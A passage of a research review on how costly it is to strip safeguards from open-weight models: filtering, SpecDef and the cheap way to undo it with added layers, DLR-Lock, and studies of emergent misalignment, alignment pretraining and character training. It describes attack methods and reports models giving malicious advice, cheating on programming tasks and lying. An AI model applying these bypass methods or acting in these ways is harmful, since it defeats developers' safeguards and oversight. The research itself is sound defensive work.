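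The results on the held-out questions support a weaker conclusion. These questions test knowledge better, because a model can memorize the answers to questions it trains on. Rescaling raised the filtered model's score from 45.3% to 54.0%, closing about three-fifths of the gap to the unfiltered model's 60.0%. The remaining gap is only six questions out of 100, and the filtered model's scores varied by four or five points from run to run, so the experiment is too small to show whether rescaling closes the gap completely.

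The comparison also omits a useful case, because Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one. If the same rescaling also helps the unfiltered model learn faster, the gap between them could reopen. This possibility matters a great deal for the claim that filtering itself contributed little or nothing, but less to an attacker, who has only the filtered model and wants to change it with little compute.

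The attack also differed from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained on papers for about 10,000 updates and tested on cleaned questions. Rosati and colleagues trained on questions like those in the test for 293 updates and tested on the full set, where always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The filtered model scored about the same, 45.3%, so some of the improvement in all four rows may come from learning how to take the test. All the runs also used plain gradient descent at one learning rate. The calculation with α² doesn't carry over directly to other training methods, and a search for the best learning rate might have narrowed the gap without any rescaling.

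A separate experiment used a very small language model that had undergone unlearning instead of filtering. Rescaling cut the number of updates needed for recovery from 280 to 25, a larger effect than any in the *Deep Ignorance* comparison. This result comes from a single run, although the researchers tried three learning rates.

These results are good reason to distrust any count of recovery steps measured on the weights exactly as the developer released them. They don't show that the 10,000-update result was an artifact. Showing that would require repeating the long attack on both models, with the best rescaling and learning rate for each. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to "these runs and budget" and say that filtering can still be useful. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

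### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers have begun to filter data for much larger models. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights, and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would push the limits of what AI can do in hacking.

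Moonshot removed the security material from two stages of training that came after pretraining proper, and kept the general coding tasks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the hacking ability had grown during these stages, from security material in general data and from security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and a program rewards success.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test asked each model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

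| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Moonshot's filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. One likely reason is that writing an attack depends mostly on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. That skill can be learned from ordinary code, so it is harder to filter out than specialist facts about viruses, which appear in relatively few documents. The base model may also have learned much about security before the stages that Moonshot filtered.

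The comparison measures the model at release, not how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the missing ability. Even if restoring it took a lot of fine-tuning, that would offer little protection here. An attacker could hope to gain about ten points by retraining the model, and by Moonshot's own figures, a rival model that anyone can download already provides half of that gain.

### Knowledge and dispositions

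All these experiments measured what a model knows or can do. Filtering gives a developer no evidence about dispositions such as refusal. An attacker can remove a filtered model's refusals as easily as any other model's, leaving a model that complies with harmful requests but lacks certain facts. The lack of those facts may be enough to prevent serious harm in a field like biology, but filtering supports a claim about the cost of restoring knowledge, not the cost of changing behavior.

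Filtering out examples of bad behavior has been less successful than filtering out facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups that removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of one group's filtered model and found no consistent gain in resistance.

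O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the difference lies in how a model acquires precise knowledge and dispositions. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that never sees them can't work it out. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a harmful request needs no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost any text. A model may even need to have seen harmful behavior to recognize and avoid it. If this is right, pretraining for a disposition would have to add suitable examples as well as remove bad ones.

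Filtering can also affect how well a model later learns to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think the token-removal model had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful. If so, fine-tuning on medical text might both restore the knowledge and weaken the refusals, because it would make the words familiar. They did not test the refusals after such an attack.

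## Attempts to prove a minimum cost

The measurements so far can't rule out a cheaper attack that nobody has tried. People trust ciphers without a proof of minimum cost because attacks on them have failed for many years, but safeguards in model weights don't have such a long record. In 2026 several researchers looked for mathematical guarantees. They found ways to make some kinds of fine-tuning slower or more expensive, but their most general results show why certain kinds of guarantee can't work.

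### What a certificate has to guarantee

In their October 2026 paper on removing information, Rosati and colleagues formally define the guarantee a developer would want. They start with one attack, 𝒜, fully specified by which weights the attacker trains, the training algorithm, the size of the updates and how the attacker picks examples. The recovery time τ(θ, 𝒜) is the number of updates this attack needs, starting from released weights θ, to bring the average error on the attacker's data down to a chosen threshold.

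A certificate is a lower bound on recovery time that holds for every attack in a stated family 𝔄:

*B*(γ(θ)) ≤ min τ(θ, 𝒜), taken over all 𝒜 in 𝔄.

Here γ(θ) is a property of the released model, such as how much information it holds about a subject, and *B* turns that property into a number of updates. A certificate of one update is worthless because any model that starts above the threshold needs at least one.

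Adding attacks to the family can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a bound for one attack is of little use for a wider family. In the same group's earlier comparison of learning rates, for example, the attack on TAR succeeded much sooner at higher rates than at the lowest. Even with a valid proof that TAR resists more than 500 updates at the lowest rate, a developer could not have inferred how long it resists at the higher ones.

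The attacker may also rewrite the weights before training, without changing the model's answers. If this is easy, a certificate has to hold for whichever version of the weights learns fastest, which is why the rescaling experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models matters. The definition counts only training updates, so a claim about cost would also need to include the cost of each update and of any preparation. A family of fine-tuning attacks does not include direct edits that remove refusals without training.

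### Why curvature limits the size of an update

In a February 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues try to slow fine-tuning by changing the curvature of the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The training algorithm uses the slope of the loss to set the direction in which each weight moves. Curvature is how quickly that slope changes as the weight moves. Where the curvature is high, a large update overshoots the low point and can leave the loss higher than before.

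A model with just two weights, *a* and *b*, shows the effect. Suppose the loss is ½(*La*² + *b*²), so the curvature is *L* in one direction and 1 in the other. An ordinary training update with learning rate η multiplies *a* by (1 − η*L*) and *b* by (1 − η). If η is greater than 2/*L*, *a* grows in magnitude at every update and training diverges, meaning the error grows instead of shrinking. The attacker therefore has to use a small learning rate, such as 1/*L*, which shrinks *b* by only a fraction 1/*L* per update. Halving *b* then takes about 6,900 updates if *L* = 10,000, whereas a single update brings both weights to zero if *L* = 1.

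For real networks, Rosati and colleagues use two standard formulas from optimization theory. In both, *L* is a limit on the curvature, ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ is the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker is heading for, and ε is how close the attacker needs to get. For ordinary gradient descent on a smooth loss, the number of updates is

*k* = *L*²‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε².

For a faster method on a bowl-shaped loss, it is

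*k* = √(2*L*‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1.

Raising *L* by a factor of 10,000 multiplies the first number by 100 million and the second by about 100.

The paper presents these formulas as the number of updates an attacker needs, but its appendix shows only that this many updates are enough, so far fewer might also be enough. It is a result in optimization theory that no method relying only on slopes can improve on the second rate for every loss of this kind, though the particular loss an attacker faces may be much easier than the worst one. The formulas explain why high curvature should slow training, but they are not a certificate in the October sense, so the case for the defense depends mainly on experiments.

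### How SpecDef changes the weights

SpecDef (short for spectral deformation) is the method that Rosati and colleagues built on this idea. It uses the fact that a matrix of weights stretches or shrinks its input by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are the matrix's singular values. The paper proves that a network's highest curvature is at least

σ(*A*) · σ₁(*B*) · σ(*C*) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂,

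where σ₁(*B*) is the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix *B*. The matrices *A* and *C* stand for the parts of the calculation on either side of it, σ(*A*) and σ(*C*) are singular values of those parts, and the two angles measure how well the directions line up. A developer who increases σ₁(*B*) therefore increases the curvature, unless the directions line up so badly that a cosine is close to zero.

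Multiplying some of a matrix's singular values by 10,000 would normally ruin the model. SpecDef adds a second matrix right after the first that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. In symbols, it splits a weight matrix into *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and replaces Σ with an enlarged version Σ̃. The added matrix is *U*ΣΣ̃⁻¹*U*ᵀ, and the two multiply out to the original:

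(*U*ΣΣ̃⁻¹*U*ᵀ)(*U*Σ̃*V*ᵀ) = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ.

The model gives the same answers as before, apart from rounding errors, but fine-tuning now operates on the enlarged matrix. If the multiplier α is large enough, any learning rate low enough to avoid divergence is also too low to change the weights in practice. Many language models stop learning at rates below about one in a million, so Rosati and colleagues suggest starting with α around a million, although smaller values sometimes worked.

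The change needs no training. On gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion weights, altering ten layers took less than 15 seconds.

### Results on two language models

In the main experiments, SpecDef enlarged the top 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Even with α set to a billion, Llama-3.1-8B's scores on general tests changed by no more than about one point.

Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned the models until they scored above 60% on the attacker's task or diverged, meaning that their error at predicting ordinary text (perplexity) had doubled. One attack tried to restore biology knowledge to a Llama model that had undergone unlearning, and another trained Llama on harmful answers. The table gives average final scores over three runs at the lowest learning rate tested for each attack. "Some" means that one or two of the three runs diverged.

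| Attack | No SpecDef | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 62% after 120 updates | 42% after 176, some diverged | 20% after 13, all diverged | 22% after 10, all diverged |
| Harmful answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 62% after 293 | 67% after 33, some diverged | 62% after 13, some diverged | 4% after 10, all diverged |
| Low-rank adaptation, gpt-oss-20b | 61% after 580 | 67% after 16, some diverged | 26% after 10, all diverged | – |

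With a high enough multiplier, every run diverged at every learning rate tested. None of the ten earlier defenses in the paper's comparison, including TAR and RepNoise, made every run diverge.

A multiplier that is too low can make the attack faster. With α = 1,000, training Llama on harmful answers took 33 updates instead of 293, and the attack on gpt-oss-20b took 16 instead of 580. Rosati and colleagues expected some speedup, because the enlarged matrices also make the slopes steeper, which produces bigger changes until training becomes unstable. They don't recommend small multipliers, but the safe value differed between attacks on the same model, so a developer who tested only the biology attack might have settled on 10,000 and left the model easier to train on harmful answers.

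They also tried three training algorithms that take curvature into account. The best of them, Muon, worked at α = 1,000, but all its runs diverged at α = 100,000.

None of these attackers tried to undo SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that someone could recover the original weights with a trivial amount of computing by combining each enlarged matrix with the one that compensates for it. Defeating SpecDef as published therefore takes little more computing than attacking the undefended model. They did not try to hide the change better, because they had found a limit that applies to hidden versions too.

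### The limit on slowing training

The limit concerns an attacker who knows that the curvature was increased. Let *M* be the largest singular value of any weight matrix, and *n* the number of layers to repair. Rosati and colleagues prove that the attacker can reduce the largest singular value from *M* to *M*^(1/*k*) by adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers, without changing the model's answers.

The proof relies on dividing one large stretch into several small ones. Suppose a developer has altered five layers and the largest singular value is 10,000. With *k* = 4, the attacker spreads the stretch over four matrices at each altered layer. Since 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000, none of them needs a singular value above 10. The attacker adds three layers for each of the five, or 15 in total.

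Llama-3.1-8B passes 4,096 numbers from layer to layer. If each added layer is a square matrix of that width, the 15 added layers hold about 250 million weights and make the model about 3% larger. A $2 fine-tuning job would then cost a few cents more. Layers in the wider parts of the network would need larger matrices, but the increase would still be modest.

The developer can't solve this problem by choosing a much larger multiplier. If *M* rises from 10,000 to 100 million, the attacker needs *k* = 8 to get back to 10, which means adding 35 layers instead of 15. Unlike a longer RSA key, a multiplier 10,000 times larger creates little extra work for the attacker.

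Rosati and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with one altered layer. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 took one added layer, undoing a million took two, and undoing a billion took three. The model then relearned the biology in 130, 100 and 30 updates respectively, compared with 80 for the same model without SpecDef. Reducing the stretch in each matrix to about 300 was enough in these tests, so the target of 10 in the example above may be stricter than an attacker needs.

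Altering every layer of a small model with 360 million weights took more computing resources, because moderate stretches in many layers multiply together. SpecDef had already more than doubled this model's size. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 made it about four times larger again, and undoing 10 million made it about ten times larger. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each update took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That would be a noticeable expense for a very large model, but the original safeguard had failed within 10 updates, and even ten times the cost of so few updates is affordable.

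### Which defenses the limit covers

The theorem applies to defenses that slow training by increasing curvature. Rosati and colleagues make two assumptions to show that all such defenses must work through the weight matrices. The first is that the input data is bounded, which holds for language models because they represent each token as a list of numbers of limited size. The second is that the fixed operations between the weight matrices don't amplify their input much or have steep or sharply changing slopes. Under these conditions, only the weights can raise the curvature without limit, and an attacker can divide up any weights the developer has enlarged. Rosati and colleagues prove this formally for a simple feed-forward network. They argue that it extends to modern language models and that any exceptions would need a "very exotic architecture".

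In places the paper makes the stronger claim that any method designed to maximize an attacker's training time is vulnerable to this attack. Its appendix doesn't support that for existing defenses. Rosati and colleagues examined models protected by TAR, RepNoise and several unlearning methods, and found singular values much like those of the original model, none above about 15. These defenses evidently don't work by increasing curvature. They seem to leave the attacker in a region where the loss is unusually flat in the directions that matter, so updates achieve little.

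Such flatness has the opposite weakness. When the group increased the curvature slightly, using SpecDef with a multiplier of 10 as an attack, the RepNoise model relearned the biology in 26 updates, after previously failing to do so within 510. The TAR model's results were less consistent. Its average score after the attack rose from 30% to 51%, and at least one run diverged. These results are experimental, and the theorem doesn't establish whether defenses of this kind work. It doesn't cover data filtering either.

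### DLR-Lock: making each update more expensive

A developer could instead accept that the attacker needs few updates and make each one require more resources. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, May 2026) takes this approach with a method from Apple called DLR-Lock.

They define the cost of adapting a model as the fewest GPU-hours any strategy needs to reach a given performance. If an attacker has to search for good settings, the failed trials count. A defense has a locking factor κ if adapting the protected model costs at least κ times as much as adapting the original. The definition excludes attackers who have the resources to train an equivalent model, either from scratch or by imitating the protected model's outputs. This measure of cost is very close to modification cost, except that it covers only compute.

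DLR-Lock uses a difference between running a model and training it. A running model can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. Training has to keep or recalculate them to work out how each weight should change. DLR-Lock replaces certain blocks of the network with chains of about 140 to 150 very thin layers, so training has many more intermediate results to store, while the total number of weights stays about the same.

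The proof shows that κ grows at least in proportion to *d*/*r*, where *d* is the width of the network and *r* the width of the thin layers, if the attacker uses plain fine-tuning and keeps every intermediate result in memory. It also assumes that the attacker needs the same amount of data as before, and that speed depends on how many examples fit in memory at once. But attackers have no reason to keep all the intermediate results. Recalculating them to save memory is a standard technique, and Sakamoto and colleagues used it in their own tests.

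For those stronger attackers, Sakamoto and colleagues took measurements by fine-tuning a protected and an unprotected version of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, on Wikipedia text at four learning rates. Reaching the protected model's best result took 6.4 times as many arithmetic operations on that model as on the original. The measured GPU time was 109 times as long, but that partly reflects slow software, and they say it overstates the extra time a well-equipped attacker would need. The protected model never matched the original's best result. These figures come from the best attacks in one set of experiments, so someone who finds a better recipe could lower the factor of 6.4.

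An attacker can also convert the thin layers back into ordinary ones. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that this costs about as much as installing the defense, and more if the attacker lacks data similar to the developer's. That cost might deter an individual who needs the model for a single task, but anyone who does the conversion can share the converted model.

Multiplying the cost of a $2.50 job by 6.4 would bring it to $16, and even multiplying it by 109 would bring it only to about $270. The defense also burdens the developer and honest users. The protected model lost up to five points on seven standard tests, and fine-tuning became more expensive for all purposes, including harmless ones. On an 8-billion-weight model with the deepest version of the defense, processing a prompt took 1.2 to 2.4 times as long.

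Sakamoto and colleagues also explain why it is hard to hide a defense in the weights. Simple rewrites of the weights that preserve the network's answers are easy to recognize and reverse. A developer could instead use training to search for weights that resist training, but that search faces the same difficulty it is meant to create. In a small test on handwritten digits, the researchers searched for weights that kept the network's behavior but had high curvature or lay far from the original. They tried 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates, but none of the searches reached such weights, even though a simple rescaling produces them.

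### Why missing information is no guarantee

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't necessarily need many updates to teach a model a dangerous subject, even if the model holds no information about it. Keeping that information out through data filtering, or removing it through unlearning, is therefore not enough to prove a high minimum cost.

They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. It is zero when the two are independent. Perfect filtering makes the weights independent of the particular documents left out, if nothing else in training depended on those documents. Perfect unlearning would make the model's internal activity independent of the correct answers, so no method of reading that activity could do better than guessing.

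Their simplest counterexample is a model with one weight, *a*. The input *X* is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the correct answer *Y* equals *X*. The model outputs *aX*. The developer releases it with *a* = 0, so the output is always 0 and holds no information about *Y*.

The attacker measures error as ½(*aX* − *Y*)². Since *Y* = *X* and *X*² = 1, this equals ½(*a* − 1)². At *a* = 0 the slope is −1, so one update with a learning rate of 1 moves *a* to 1, and the model then answers every question correctly. The example also applies to filtering, because a developer can release *a* = 0 without having seen the attacker's data. Therefore, a certificate that is based only on missing information and has to cover this model and this attack cannot guarantee that the attacker will need more than one update.

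The model learns so quickly because its input already contains everything the task requires, and it only has to learn the connection from input to output. Similarly, a language model trained on ordinary biology may already have much of the knowledge needed to learn some dangerous material.

Two models with equally little information can respond completely differently to the same attack. Suppose the model instead outputs *abX*, where *a* and *b* are its weights. If it is released with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, it outputs 0, and one update again teaches it the task. If it is released with both weights at 0, its output and lack of information are the same, but both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never changes either weight. An attacker could easily get around this by changing a weight slightly by hand.

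Rosati and colleagues found the same thing with a small but real language model. They froze Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights, and added a part to sort news stories into four topics. They set this part so that its internal representation was zero for every story, then made versions that differed only in the scale of one frozen matrix. All the versions gave identical outputs. At full scale, a typical run reached 70% accuracy after one update. At 2% of that scale it took 306 updates, and at 1.5% none of the five runs reached 70% within 500 updates. The apparent resistance arose only because the learning rate was too low for the reduced scale. The group showed mathematically that an attacker who raises the rate to suit the scale recovers the full-scale result.

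Information can also remain in a model without affecting its behavior much. In another of the paper's examples, a one-weight model is trained on a single harmful example and then on many safe ones. Each safe update shrinks the weight, so the harmful example affects the output less, but the weight's sign still reveals exactly what the example was. The amount of information a model holds therefore does not determine how it behaves at release, and neither determines the recovery time.

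These constructions rule out a universal guarantee, but they don't show that filtered models usually recover quickly. Rosati and colleagues write that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack, for example by starting the model further from the attacker's goal. A proof would need additional assumptions that exclude cases like the one-weight model.

### What a usable proof would have to constrain

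A certificate has to limit how much progress an attacker can make with each update. Rosati and colleagues suggest that it would need to control how strongly changes in the weights affect the model's outputs, and how that sensitivity changes during training. Measuring the sensitivity only at release is not enough, because fine-tuning can increase it. The proof would also need limits on the size of the updates.

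Their own calculation shows that a certain number of updates is enough for the attack to succeed if the sensitivity stays high enough. This gives an upper bound on the attacker's work, but the developer needs a lower bound.

Any limit on the attacker also needs a justification. A developer can't force someone who holds the weights to make only small updates, even if the proof assumes them. SpecDef does justify its limit, on the grounds that larger updates wreck the model, but it fails because the attacker can first cheaply change the model so that they no longer do. A proof for a serious security claim would have to cover such preparation and convert updates into money or GPU-hours.

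In the February paper, Rosati and colleagues suggest looking beyond training dynamics, for instance to hardware that checks what software is running or encryption that lets people use a model without reading its weights. Either would restrict what users can do with the model, so the developer's claim would no longer be about weights that users can freely alter.

### Accidental misuse

The theorem about added layers assumes an attacker who knows about the defense and wants to remove it. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service has no such aim. Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, from security, where somebody is. They think slower training could still help with safety by stopping people from removing refusals by accident and by protecting against training that unintentionally rewards unsafe behavior. Against deliberate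 attackers, they expect it to deter only those with little skill or money.

For accidental loss of refusals, the family of attacks could be limited to the standard training programs at their usual settings. If a SpecDef model had a high enough multiplier, this training would diverge, and the user would notice that something was wrong instead of ending up with a working model that had lost its refusals.

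SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is a drawback because many people download open-weight models to adapt them. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions can slow training on only some kinds of data. According to their October paper, related work on reshaping curvature already offers guarantees under specified assumptions about the attack.

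## Dispositions other than refusal

Most of the modification costs reported so far are for removing refusals or restoring dangerous knowledge. A developer may care just as much whether a model is honest, accepts human oversight and doesn't pursue harmful aims. Papers on tamper resistance rarely test these dispositions, so the best evidence comes from research on how training shapes a model's character. In those experiments, training on a few thousand examples, and in one case fewer than two hundred, changed such dispositions broadly. These figures are upper bounds on the number of examples needed, because most of the researchers weren't trying to minimize it.

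### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The second control suggests that the model learned something about the intent behind the answers as well as how to write insecure code.

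In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training on bad advice. They made sets of 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then gave each model 44 unrelated prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. All the sets of incorrect advice caused broad misalignment, and the sets of correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

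A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree. Safety training had therefore given little protection against this misalignment, and a defense that preserves refusals may not preserve any other disposition.

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong or 75% of the code was insecure, so producing it took at most about 1,500 bad answers for health and 4,500 for code. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed refusals with only 10 to 100 examples, but those examples demonstrated the unwanted behavior directly. A few thousand answers about medicine, by contrast, changed how the model behaved on almost everything.

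Emergent misalignment also occurs in smaller models and with smaller changes to the weights. Wang and colleagues describe work by Turner and colleagues (2025), who induced it in models with as few as 500 million weights. They also induced it with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, the smallest change that low-rank adaptation can make. Some of their models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time, so the damage to usefulness was slight. A more recent replication, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), found misalignment rates between 17% and 35% across its models and subjects.

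Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by breaking GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, each of which responds to some pattern in text. The feature with the most control over misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including bad ones, and that training on bad advice makes the model favor characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

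If this is right, a developer can't establish the minimum cost of changing a model's honesty by testing only attacks that target honesty, because the cheapest attack might use data on another subject, such as car maintenance.

### Restoring good behavior

Reversing the change took much less data. Wang and colleagues continued training the insecure-code model on secure code, and after 35 updates on about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the insecure code, left 0.5% misaligned after the same number of updates.

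The 6,000 examples were the size of a dataset, not the minimum that would work, and the 120 examples returned a model to a state it had been in shortly before. The two numbers therefore don't show that good behavior takes one-fiftieth as many examples to install as bad behavior. The repair was also incomplete. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not fully returned to their original level after 180 updates, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

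*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. It examines three common remedies, including fine-tuning the misaligned model on helpful, honest and harmless answers. Models fine-tuned this way could pass the standard tests and still become broadly misaligned when a prompt resembled the data that had caused the misalignment. The 120 examples may therefore have removed only the misalignment that the 44 prompts could reveal.

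### Drift back toward pretraining behavior

Reversal this quick would make sense if fine-tuning only ever stretches a model away from a stable state that it acquired in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this property elasticity. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. Let |*D*₁| be the size of the pretraining data and |*D*₂| the much smaller size of the data used to align the model. When a small third dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each of the first two gets worse by amounts Δ₁ and Δ₂, and in their theory

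|*D*₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |*D*₂| · Δ₂.

They compare this to two springs joined end to end under the same force, where the stiffer spring stretches less. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the disturbance does roughly 10,000 times as much damage to the alignment as to the pretraining.

The theorem describes an idealized model that learns all three datasets together, and it assumes that the text follows a particular statistical distribution. In practice, fine-tuning comes last, so the order of training might matter as much as the amounts of data.

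To test the idea, Ji and colleagues trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The good behavior was writing positive film reviews in one experiment and answering safely in the other. Models trained on more good examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower when they were trained on the bad examples. The decline then slowed, as expected if the models were approaching their pretraining behavior. The initial drop was also faster in larger models (up to 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining.

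If that pattern holds generally, a developer can't make a disposition harder to remove by adding more of the same fine-tuning data. But the bad examples pushed the models in the same direction as a return to pretrained behavior would, so it is hard to tell such a return from ordinary learning. A cleaner test would be to train an aligned model on neutral data and check whether it drifts.

### Alignment during pretraining

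If pretraining shapes a disposition more durably than later training, a developer could try to instill it during pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only what the text contained about AI. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

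The test had 4,174 questions on matters such as deception, avoiding shutdown and seeking power, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not in the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any chat training.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
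|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that a disposition, unlike a scientific fact, can't simply be filtered out. Some of the difference remained after about 4 billion tokens of ordinary chat and safety training. After that training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

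Tice and colleagues also ran the neutral test, fine-tuning the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. The rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly the same, with no sign of the drift that Ji and colleagues predict. For claims about accidental change, this is among the best evidence available for any disposition.

However, it may not extend to other harmless data. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested models that had learned compassion for animals from documents added late in pretraining. Fine-tuning them to be generally helpful lowered their compassion scores to 1.12 standard deviations below those of the untrained base model. After fine-tuning on code, the scores did not differ significantly from the base model's. Programming data may affect values less because it has little to do with them, but many customers fine-tune on conversations.

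Alignment pretraining gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning on harmful data. Tice and colleagues used low-rank adaptation to fine-tune all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, including the one that had started with the lowest rate of misalignment. In this case, a disposition that had lasted through hundreds of millions of tokens of harmless training did not survive fine-tuning on a narrow dataset of harmful advice.

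Installing the disposition was also inexpensive. The group got most of the benefit by adding the documents only at the end, in 1 billion tokens of extra pretraining, half of them synthetic. This training takes about 38 GPU-hours, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token and at the GPU speed assumed earlier. It costs less than $70 at the $1.75 an hour that Tice and colleagues assume, and by their figures the synthetic text would cost about $250. Adding the misaligned documents late also raised misalignment, so someone who wants a badly behaved model can use the same method.

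### Character training under opposing rewards

Developers usually shape a model's character after pretraining, often from a written list of principles called a constitution. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three open-weight models, with 4 to 8 billion weights, to adopt each of 11 characters, including a caring one and a saboteur who hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. They trained on comparisons of answers written in and out of character, then on 12,000 transcripts in which the model described itself or talked to itself. The method worked for malicious characters as well as benign ones, with little or no loss of general ability. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a Gemma model needed more than about 2 million tokens before it improved, so smaller amounts of data may have no effect.

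Maiya and colleagues found that trained characters withstood hostile prompts better than characters set by an instruction alone. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used a harder test, further training, in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They first taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules. Three required it to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation, and the other two were harmless preferences, for certain cheeses and for America. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking the rules.

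In the first experiment, training rewarded models for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the models with character training gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests like these, compared with 82% for the original model. By 120 steps, the difference had almost disappeared. When the researchers also kept rewarding the model for following the constitution on other prompts, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%. The constitution's rule against harm seems to have contributed little even to the delay, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule learned about as slowly.

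The second experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with character training also learned to cheat.

Other parts of the character lasted longer. After the training on programming tasks, the models with character training still cheated about half as often as the original model on a separate test of short written tasks. After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more on an honesty test, while the models with character training barely changed. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived both experiments, but the preference for America often faded.

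Khursheed and colleagues used one model and ran character training once per constitution, so the details could differ in other models or runs. The honesty result is also uncertain, because character training had not clearly made the models more honest in the first place. The models' rate of lying fell in the early stages but returned to near its original level by the end.

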